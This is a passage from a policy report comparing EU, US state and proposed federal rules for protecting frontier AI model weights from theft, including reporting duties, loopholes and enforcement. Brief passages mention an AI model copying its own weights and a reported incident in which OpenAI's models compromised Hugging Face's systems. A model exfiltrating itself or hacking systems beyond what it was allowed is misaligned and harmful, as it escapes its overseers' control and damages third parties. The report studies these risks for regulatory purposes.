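So the code requires developers to plan for roughly OC3 attackers, although it never uses the term. This is a weaker requirement than reaching SL3, because RAND's levels also describe how likely a system should be to stop the attacker, whereas a developer's stated goal only has to specify which attackers the protections are for. The likelihood depends on Commitment 6, which requires developers to keep the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised access "acceptable" but lets them write their own criteria for acceptable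 risk. Two developers could therefore state the same goal and accept very different chances of having their weights stolen.

These criteria can still stop a signatory from developing, selling or using a model. Measure 4.2 allows it to continue only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the criteria must include a safety margin in case protections fail. If a developer concluded that thieves could probably take a dangerous model, it would have to improve its security before going any further.

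The code is least clear about state attackers. A developer must include them in its security goal if it expects them to attack, and the most capable models are an obvious target for foreign intelligence agencies. But the developer makes that forecast itself, and it has a reason to understate the threat. A company that names foreign intelligence agencies in its goal and builds protections that fall a little short breaks the code, even though it may have much better security than a company that complies by naming only the required minimum and meeting it.

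The AI Office could correct this by rejecting goals that leave out an attacker the developer should have expected, using the developer's own statements as evidence. Google DeepMind, for example, has recognised that well-resourced states might want to steal models that greatly help with cyberattacks. A company that says this in its public policy would find it hard to convince the AI Office that it expects only criminals to try.

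### Meeting the goal

Measure 6.2 requires protections that meet the security goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists 25 objectives, each with one or more default measures. The table shows eight of the objectives.

| Objective | Default measure | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold them | How to keep the register accurate |
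| Prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage | Access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts about such copying | How quickly someone must respond |
| Protect weights in storage and in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys in a dedicated security chip | Which products to use |
| Protect weights while a model is running | Confidential computing, where appropriate | Whether it is appropriate |
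| Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation of people and software, enforced with multifactor authentication and checked at least every six months | Who needs access |
| Reduce the risk that weights leave through an interface | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | What the limit is |
| Keep hostile recruits out | Background checks on staff and contractors who might gain access | How thorough the checks are |
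| Find gaps in access controls | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems | How often, and with what resources |

The default encryption measure also covers where the developer keeps the key. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, too many to guess, so a thief would look for a stored copy instead. Another default allows decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its data when the power is off.

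Developers may replace a default measure, for instance because it doesn't suit their infrastructure, but the alternative has to achieve the same objective. Suppose a company's training software creates thousands of snapshots of the weights each week, so any register of where copies are stored soon becomes outdated. The company could instead encrypt each copy with a separate key and record every use of a key. If those records accounted for every copy, the company would meet the objective without a conventional register. It would not meet the objective by asking team leaders every few months to list the copies they know about.

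This resembles the hybrid clause for remote access in the discussion of targets and checklists, but that clause required the developer to convince the regulator before replacing the default. The code lets the developer make the change first and justify it later in a report. That is faster, but a developer could protect its weights with a poor substitute for months before the AI Office read about it.

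The code makes clear, as such clauses often don't, that completing the list of measures in Appendix 4 isn't enough. Those measures are only part of what a developer needs to meet its goal, so a developer that had implemented every default measure would still be in breach if it knew of an easy route for an OC3 attacker and did nothing about it.

Appendix 4 covers the needs specific to weights better than most of the general security standards do. It requires an inventory of copies, measures against insiders and protection for weights in use. It is weak on limiting how fast data can leave. The hypothetical company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lost its weights in under three minutes. The code would have required an alert about copying to unmanaged devices, but few security teams could react that fast. The code also requires limits on output from interfaces with access to the weights, but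 it sets no maximum.

The AI Office could still object that the objective is to *prevent* unauthorised copying, and that an alert that comes too late doesn't prevent it. This would be a strong argument, but someone with technical knowledge would have to make it, so a numerical limit would be easier to enforce.

The code is also lenient about outside checks. It calls for regular independent security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. A company with a large security team could reasonably decide that this doesn't apply to it, although even a skilled team can overlook flaws in a system it designed. The defaults also include red-teaming and tests of employees' integrity, but the company may run these itself.

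### Where the duty starts and stops

The security commitment applies throughout a model's life, including development before any release, until the developer securely deletes the weights or they become publicly available for download. The text doesn't specify who has to publish them, so a leak that let anyone download the weights would presumably end the duty. The duty would continue after a theft by one intelligence agency, because the developer could still prevent others from getting a copy.

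Developers may also introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. This is practical, since early snapshots from a training run are often of little use to a thief. But capability can rise quickly towards the end of training, and a company can't install confidential computing or vet a whole team in a few days. A developer that relies on staging must therefore forecast when it will need each protection. The code already requires a related forecast, in which the developer estimates, for each risk it divides into tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

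A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with downloadable weights. A developer's duty under the commitment can therefore end as soon as another company releases the weights of a stronger model.

Deciding when one model is inferior to another is harder. Suppose a closed model is worse than a public one at mathematics and programming but better at virology. Comparing average scores would exempt it, even though a thief might want it for its virology. Commitment 6 doesn't specify how to make the comparison. Samwald and colleagues give a stricter test for deciding whether a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. The test covers each systemic risk separately, requires the model to score no higher than the reference model on all relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and adds a margin for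 uncertainty. Using the same method for the security exemption would keep the virology model protected.

The glossary clarifies that such comparisons concern a single version of a model. Developers often keep an internal version without the training that makes the public version refuse dangerous requests. The internal version may be better at harmful tasks than any downloadable model even if the public version isn't, so the developer should compare it separately before relaxing any protection.

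The code gives small and medium-sized companies no general exemption from Commitment 6, but it lets them give less detail in their reports and, where proportionate, comply in simpler ways.

### What developers must report

The final chapter mentions RAND only once, in Measure 7.3, which covers the Model Report that a developer sends to the AI Office for each model it places on the market. The report must describe the security goal, all the protections in place, how they meet the goal and why any substitute for a default measure is good enough. It must also explain how far the protections align with international standards "or other relevant guidance", and the code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance.

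A developer can comply with this measure at any RAND level. It could report that it has adopted all of RAND's SL3 controls, or that it has adopted half and has reasons for omitting the rest. It could probably describe how its protections align with ISO/IEC 27001 without mentioning RAND. The AI Office would learn much less from that, because ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't specify an attacker. If the AI Office asked every developer to compare its controls with RAND's list, it could see how developers differ without requiring any of them to reach a particular level.

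The developer has to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, and the interim version needn't describe the security goal. Developers update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

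This timing works better for product safety than for preventing theft. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, uses it for its own research from April and starts selling it in September. The weights are worth stealing from March, but the AI Office may not see the Model Report until September. Before then, it should receive the developer's safety and security framework, which is more general. Developers have to complete this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has systemic risk, and send it to the AI Office within five business days. The framework describes which protections the developer would need at each tier of risk, but it doesn't have to contain the security goal or explain how well a particular system meets it.

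If someone steals the weights, the deadlines are much shorter. The developer must send an initial report within five days of learning of a serious breach, updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm "if possible". Repairing the harm usually isn't possible with stolen weights, so the developer could close the case while the thief still has a working copy.

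The public learns less than the AI Office. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the protections, but the code doesn't explicitly require it to state the security goal. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of the defences would help attackers. Naming the class of attacker a developer aims to stop would reveal much less and would let outsiders compare companies.

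### How SL3 entered and left the text

Two of the earlier drafts set SL3 as the expected level, but the first draft did not. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). It called for developers to describe security measures in proportion to the risk, and included a question for readers about which cybersecurity standards should apply.

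Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in December, signatories would protect weights against well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged signatories to work towards SL4 or above if they expected state attackers. The experts explained that readers of the first draft had wanted more concrete measures, and said they expected comments on the chosen level.

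The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made the level more explicit. It would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and to adopt protections in line with at least SL4 if they could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers. The final version of July 2025 contains neither requirement.

| Version | Level | Status of the listed measures | What the developer protects | Outside security reviews |
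|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None | Options to consider | Weights and the information needed to train or use the model | Mentioned as an option |
| Second draft, December 2024 | SL3; SL4 or above encouraged against states | Required | Weights and related assets, such as unpublished research insights | Frequent, by an accredited reviewer |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least SL3 or equivalent; SL4 if OC4 attackers are foreseeable | Examples | Weights, research insights, training data and code | Regular, as necessary, given as an example |
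| Final code, July 2025 | The developer's own goal, covering at least roughly OC3 attackers | Required, but replaceable | Weights and physical infrastructure | Regular, where internal expertise is inadequate |

The second and third drafts used SL3 in different senses. In the second draft, the SL3 "benchmark" meant RAND's list of controls, to which the draft added a long list of its own. It also suggested measuring whether 100% of the copies of the weights had the required protections. The third draft referred to the SL3 *goal*, which is to withstand an OC3 attacker, and presented the listed measures as illustrations.

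The European Commission's third draft attributes that change to feedback that the security measures were too prescriptive. The experts had received 336 responses to a survey on the second draft. One paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, makes this complaint about the measures for stored weights. It recommends measures based on risk and outcomes, and deference to technical standards such as ISO 27001 and SP 800-53 where feasible. Because it doesn't mention SL3, it is evidence of opposition to the checklist but not to that level.

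The removal of SL3 between March and July 2025 is harder to explain. The drafts include notes on what changed and why, but the final chapter has none, and the public record doesn't appear to show who argued for the removal. Some plausible reasons have little to do with lobbying. RAND wrote that its levels were not meant as a standard. A reference to SL3 would also have made duties under EU law depend on a report by a private US organisation. Describing the attacker in the code's own glossary avoids that problem.

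The final code is weaker than the third draft. It has no explicit trigger for SL4 and doesn't require developers to show that their protections are equivalent to SL3. It also no longer requires protection for research insights, training data or code. The term "associated assets" now appears only in the glossary's definition of exfiltration.

The final code is stricter in one respect, though, because a developer has to adopt each default measure in Appendix 4 or justify a replacement. Under the third draft, it could have treated the measures as suggestions as long as it met the SL3 goal another way. The change may well have made the code easier to enforce, since listed measures are easier to check than a target.

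The evaluator METR based a sample framework for companies on the third draft of the code. The sample called for security measures that meet at least the SL3 goals, with stricter ones for riskier models. METR (2025) issued a revised sample in November, based on the final code. A company that had adopted the earlier wording would have promised to meet a named level that the final code doesn't require.

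### What signatories and the AI Office do with the code

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page that follows the drafting. Article 55 still applies to Meta, and the AI Office is likely to compare Meta's approach with that of the signatories.

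Signatories needn't publish their security goals, so the best public evidence of those goals is usually their general safety policies. Stelling, Yang and colleagues' *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) collects passages from leading AI companies' public documents that are relevant to the safety and security measures in the code's third draft. These passages show what companies have promised or described, but not whether the protections work.

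The policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest where disputes could arise. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, but the code's definition of insiders has no such exception and explicitly includes industrial spies. ASL-3 might therefore fall short of the code's minimum if Anthropic used it unchanged as its security goal, though Anthropic may have stated a broader goal in its reports to the AI Office.

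Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for several kinds of dangerous capability. The measures this level adds to SL2 address the same broad groups of attackers as the code. SL2+ would meet the code's minimum if those measures could stop ten professionals with €1 million, but the level's name doesn't show whether they could. The recommendation is for the whole field, so the company's own goal may be higher.

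The AI Office has had the power to examine such questions since 2 August 2026. Developers of new models already had to comply with the Act before then, but the Commission couldn't enforce it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can now request information, demand access to models and recall them from the market. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then, many of those models may be less capable than some downloadable model and therefore exempt from the code's security commitment.

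A recall would do little about weak security, since it would take the model away from customers but leave the weights on the developer's servers. It would be more useful for the AI Office to request information, such as the register of copies of the weights, the latest red-team results and the reasons for leaving state attackers out of a security goal. Outsiders may not hear about such requests, because EU law protects the confidentiality of what developers submit, so the AI Office may have challenged developers' goals even if no cases are public.

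## Requiring disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to explain their security publicly, whereas signatories of the EU code explain theirs to a regulator, mostly in confidence. If a company doesn't follow what it published, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security.

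### The wording on weights

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its weight-security requirement applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup with few customers could therefore train a frontier model without publishing anything about how it secures the weights.

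A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects. One is the cybersecurity that stops internal or external parties from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. The act doesn't specify how capable those parties might be, how likely the practices should be to stop them, or which controls to use. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

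The act doesn't define "unreleased model weights." The phrase most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include those of a model it sells through an app, but a developer could argue that it covers only models that aren't yet on the market. The clause also leaves unclear whether an AI model that copies its own weights is an internal party. The EU code explicitly covers self-copying by a model.

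New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds and the same clause on weights as California's law. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it, so a description that satisfied California might not be detailed enough for New York.

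New York's act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. This office could probably define what "in detail" means, for instance by requiring each framework to name the attackers the developer plans for. It would have a weaker case for requiring developers to withstand those attackers, because the act itself doesn't require this.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats California's clause on weights word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must register with the state, but they don't need a framework until 1 January 2028. From then, they must describe their own practices and follow them. Nee's description of the act as a duty to adopt safeguards from 2027 is therefore too strong.

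The table compares the three laws, partly on the basis of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" weight security | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it | Same as California |
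| When a weight theft is reportable | If it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for the report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

### Thefts that nobody has to report

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign intelligence agency steals a model's weights and uses the model to look for flaws in other countries' software, and the developer discovers the theft the next day. A signatory of the EU code would have five days to send the AI Office an initial report. Under the state laws, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury,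 and the developer might never learn that the harm was connected to the stolen model.

The laws also count harm from a catastrophic risk as an incident. Such harm can include more than $1 billion in lost property, but the loss has to come from something the model does, such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. A theft wouldn't qualify just because the weights were worth more than $1 billion.

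The deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury is 24 hours. This does little for stolen weights, because a theft becomes an incident only after it has hurt someone. By then, a report could only help authorities prevent further injuries.

New York's original definition was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, developers would have had to report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours if the access suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The amendment replaced this with California's wording. Matching laws are easier for companies to follow, but the change removed an early warning of theft. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later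 one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws don't specify what investigation should follow an incident report or what evidence the developer must keep. Under the incident rules, a developer could report a theft and then overwrite the logs that show how the thief got in.

California's act uses a wider definition of an incident in its section on whistleblowers, where a weight theft also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the act protects, since they must be responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. An employee who works on preventing weight theft should therefore qualify, and can tell the attorney general about reasonable suspicions that the company isn't following its framework. California may be most likely to learn of a broken promise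 about weights this way, because outsiders can't see how a company handles them.

### How a company's own promise becomes binding

Suppose a developer's published framework requires two employees to approve every transfer of weights out of its training cluster. If a manager later lets one engineer move the weights alone, the company has failed to comply with its own framework. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is, without having to prove theft.

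The main strength of this mechanism is that two-person approval became enforceable once the company published it, without the legislature having to know it was a good idea. The company can also replace it with a better control without waiting for anyone to amend the law.

A developer can also replace its framework with a weaker one. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until then, the public could be reading a promise that the company has already withdrawn. The justification would still show that the company had lowered its security and why.

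A developer can also redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the type of information it removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could easily justify redacting the configuration of a gateway to the weights, because those details could help a thief. Redacting the class of attacker it plans for would be harder to justify as necessary.

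The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so a developer that falsely claimed to have excellent weight security could be liable even if it made the claim outside its framework.

The penalties are small compared with the cost of security. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. If a company promised the $300 million-a-year security measure from the earlier invented example and then dropped it, it would have to pay the maximum fine 300 times a year to lose what it saved. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so an attorney general might try to count each day or each server. But for most large developers,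 the publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

Starting in 2028, Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements. The audits are meant to help outsiders tell whether a company keeps its promises. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and other materials it reasonably needs, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Failing to arrange an audit is itself a violation, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill text.

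The audit may be weaker on weight security than on other subjects. The act requires the auditor to have experience with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", which differs from expertise in network security. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience. The state also receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, so its officials may not see what the auditor found out about the weights. The act leaves the method of testing weight security to general auditing standards.

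### A developer that promises little

An invented developer publishes one sentence about its weights:

> We protect unreleased model weights with encryption, access controls and monitoring appropriate to the risk.

The company encrypts the stored weights and requires a password to open them, but 400 researchers have that password. It logs every access, though nobody reads the logs unless something breaks. It doesn't limit how much data can leave the cluster. The company follows its published practices exactly for a year.

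California would have difficulty penalising this company. The attorney general could argue that the framework doesn't comply because the sentence doesn't describe *how* the company secures its weights, but no court appears to have ruled on how much description is enough. The attorney general could also call the words "appropriate to the risk" misleading, but the company would reply that it had made that judgement reasonably and in good faith.

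New York would probably reject the sentence because it contains so little detail. The company could then add that about 400 researchers have access to the weights and that staff check the logs after a problem. The new text would be much more informative and might well comply, but the weights would be no safer.

An Illinois auditor would find the encryption, access controls and monitoring that the company promised. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, and a good auditor might use it to criticise the shared password. But the auditor's main task is to determine whether the company has complied, and the auditor would probably find that it has.

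If one of the 400 researchers then copied the weights and sold them to a criminal group, the company might not have broken any of the three laws. It also wouldn't have to report the theft until someone got hurt. But a more careful rival that promised two-person approval and skipped it once could face a fine. Because the laws penalise companies for breaking their own promises, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less.

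### What developers have published

Five developers make very different promises in their safety policies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use RAND's levels only in their recommendations to the industry.

The other three policies date from 2025, before California's duty began, and the companies may have changed their wording since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required security controls that met the company's own "High" standard for models with dangerous capabilities, and gave examples. xAI, now part of SpaceX, stated in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 promised protections against hacking and theft, but for the most dangerous models it did so only as far as they were technically feasible and commercially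 practicable.

| Developer | Attackers named | Level or standard named |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | For SL2+, insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government | SL2+, SL3 and SL4, as recommendations for the field |
| Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Its own ASL-3; roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI (2025) | No particular class | Its own "High" standard |
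| xAI (2025) | Motivated attackers outside government | None |
| Meta (2025) | No particular class | None |

A promise that names an attacker is easier to enforce than one that doesn't, even if it is very short. If xAI repeated its 2025 statement today while knowing of an easy way for a criminal group to steal its weights, an attorney general could call the statement misleading. An attorney general would find it much harder to prove that Meta had failed to do something commercially practicable, because Meta knows far more than the state about what its security would cost.

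None of the five binds itself to a RAND level, and a company can fall short of a recommendation to the industry without breaking a commitment. Companies can also keep ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California could still act on a misleading statement in the voluntary policy, but the duty to comply applies only to the framework.

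### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of these laws mostly accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee good security. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for lawmakers in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own practices and disclose the reasoning behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) made a similar case when the law was new, calling it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

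John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Checklists for weight security go out of date for the same reason.

Disclosure can also show which developers are behind on security. A business customer or insurer can see which frameworks plan for insider threats and ask the other developers why theirs don't mention them. A company that writes one vague sentence while its rivals write several pages may be embarrassed. But readers can compare only what companies promise, and a company with a modest framework may have excellent security that its lawyers preferred not to describe. The law firm Akerman likens the approach to "buyer beware", and found in June that neither California nor New York had a clear way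 to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

Each framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This requirement may be the part of the laws most useful for a future security standard. If NIST or an industry body published a standard for protecting weights, the existing laws would require every large developer to explain its approach to it. A developer could decline to use the standard, but it would have to say so publicly. After a year or two, lawmakers would know which parts most companies had adopted and which they had found impractical.

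The laws will produce much less evidence about thefts. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Developers don't have to report a theft that injured nobody, so the summary could show no thefts even if several developers had their weights stolen that year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports, so they have different interests in how the law develops.

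The legislature could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to report every known theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. It should probably keep a higher threshold for unauthorised access, because otherwise developers would have to report minor incidents, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder. Reports are already exempt from California's public records law, so a developer could report a theft without alerting other potential thieves.

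### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public case in which California has penalised a developer over how it secures its model weights. New York and Illinois can't enforce their framework duties yet.

California's largest case against a frontier developer concerns a different failure. The state opened a formal investigation in August 2026, after OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

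Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, called the omission a mistake. A theft of weights that injured nobody would also fall outside the law's incident rules.

California may now go beyond disclosure. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November, his office announced recommendations for mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The proposals would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving that to the companies, and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according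 to *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026).

These recommendations are not law. If the baseline came to include weight security, the hypothetical company with 400 password holders could no longer comply just by keeping a weak commitment. California would have to decide which attackers developers must withstand or which controls they must use, a choice it avoided in SB 53. New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53 and might copy its successor, unless Congress overrides state laws first.

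## Setting requirements through US federal bills, orders and contracts

Congress could override the state laws and set the minimum level of weight security that they lack, but so far it has done neither. The executive branch can act without a new law, though less broadly. The president can give orders to agencies and restrict exports under existing statutes, and a department can refuse to buy from companies that don't meet its security terms. Requiring every frontier developer to secure its weights would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

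The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and it was still pending before two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's (2026) *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, published after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add language on containing AI models. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

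The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Democrats will then take control of the House, and a rewrite that would protect stronger state rules is under way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The July text is still the most detailed federal proposal on weight security, and the new version will probably keep much of it.

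### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties that concern weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Report theft of weights or unauthorised access to them |
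| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The federal bill would cover many of the startups that fall below California's revenue threshold, because $50 million over three years is a low threshold for a company that trains frontier models. But a company that had spent $20 billion on its models and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, where it would have to report a theft of its weights but not explain how it prevents theft. Anthropic's proposal for federal law avoids this by covering developers that exceed either a revenue or a spending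 threshold.

The bill also lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. That works if 10<sup>26</sup> operations become cheap and produce only ordinary models. But if better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with less computation, its developer would fall outside the law unless Congress amended it.

### How a regulation could create a federal minimum

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework must include information on how the developer secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The word "nonpublic" avoids the ambiguity of California's "unreleased". But on its own, this clause would have the same weakness as the state laws, because a company could comply by promising only modest security and keeping that promise.

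A separate provision could change that by requiring a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law that set "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The regulations would have to address every subject a framework must cover, including weight security, and the Under Secretary would have to review them at least once a year.

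The Under Secretary could interpret this task in two ways. An invented regulation that asked only for better disclosure might read:

> A framework shall name the classes of attacker against which the developer protects nonpublic model weights, and describe the controls it uses against each.

One that set a security level might read:

> A framework shall contain protocols under which an OC3 attacker would be unlikely to obtain nonpublic model weights.

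The hypothetical company that gave 400 researchers the same password could satisfy the first regulation by describing its poor security in more detail, but it would have to change its system to satisfy the second, because a developer must implement and comply with whatever its framework contains. The second regulation would in effect make the goal of SL3 a legal requirement for every large US developer, without Congress having to agree on a level.

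It is uncertain whether the bill allows the second regulation. The bill defines a framework as a set of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and minimum requirements for protocols could reasonably cover how well the protocols work. But the bill's list of a framework's contents consists mostly of information about what the developer does, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart". A developer that didn't want to meet an OC3 requirement could argue in court that Congress had authorised only rules about documents. Since 2024, US courts have had to decide such questions for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

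The bill also does not connect the regulations to its penalties. Trahan's summary states that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the bill's section on frameworks does not mention those requirements, and the bill's fines apply only to violations of that section. A company whose framework covered all the listed subjects but ignored the regulations could argue that nobody could fine it. Congress could fix both problems with one sentence that allows the Under Secretary to set minimum levels of security and makes it a violation to fall below them.

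If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, for example, the regulations would be due by 28 August. The government would have less than six months to appoint the Under Secretary, hire staff, publish a proposal, consider public comments and issue the final text. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks by 1 March 2028. With so little time, the office would probably borrow an existing description of the attacker. The EU code's description, ten professionals with €1 million, would be convenient because most of the companies concerned have already agreed to plan for such an attack.

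### Reporting thefts that have hurt nobody

The FRONTIER Act treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm. The developer must report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. The EU code allows five days, and the state laws might never require a report.

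The duty may be too broad, because an engineer who opens the wrong folder has also had unauthorised access. The Under Secretary must review every report a developer submits, so many trivial reports could delay the response to a real theft. Limiting the duty to cases where the access could have led to copying or tampering would solve this.

A report must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, such as the route the thief took. The bill doesn't explicitly require developers to preserve their logs, a gap that LaRoche also found in the state laws. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress an anonymised summary of incidents every year. The summaries would give lawmakers some idea of how often thieves succeed, which they can't learn from California's incident reports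 or the companies' frameworks. The summaries would still omit thefts that developers failed to notice.

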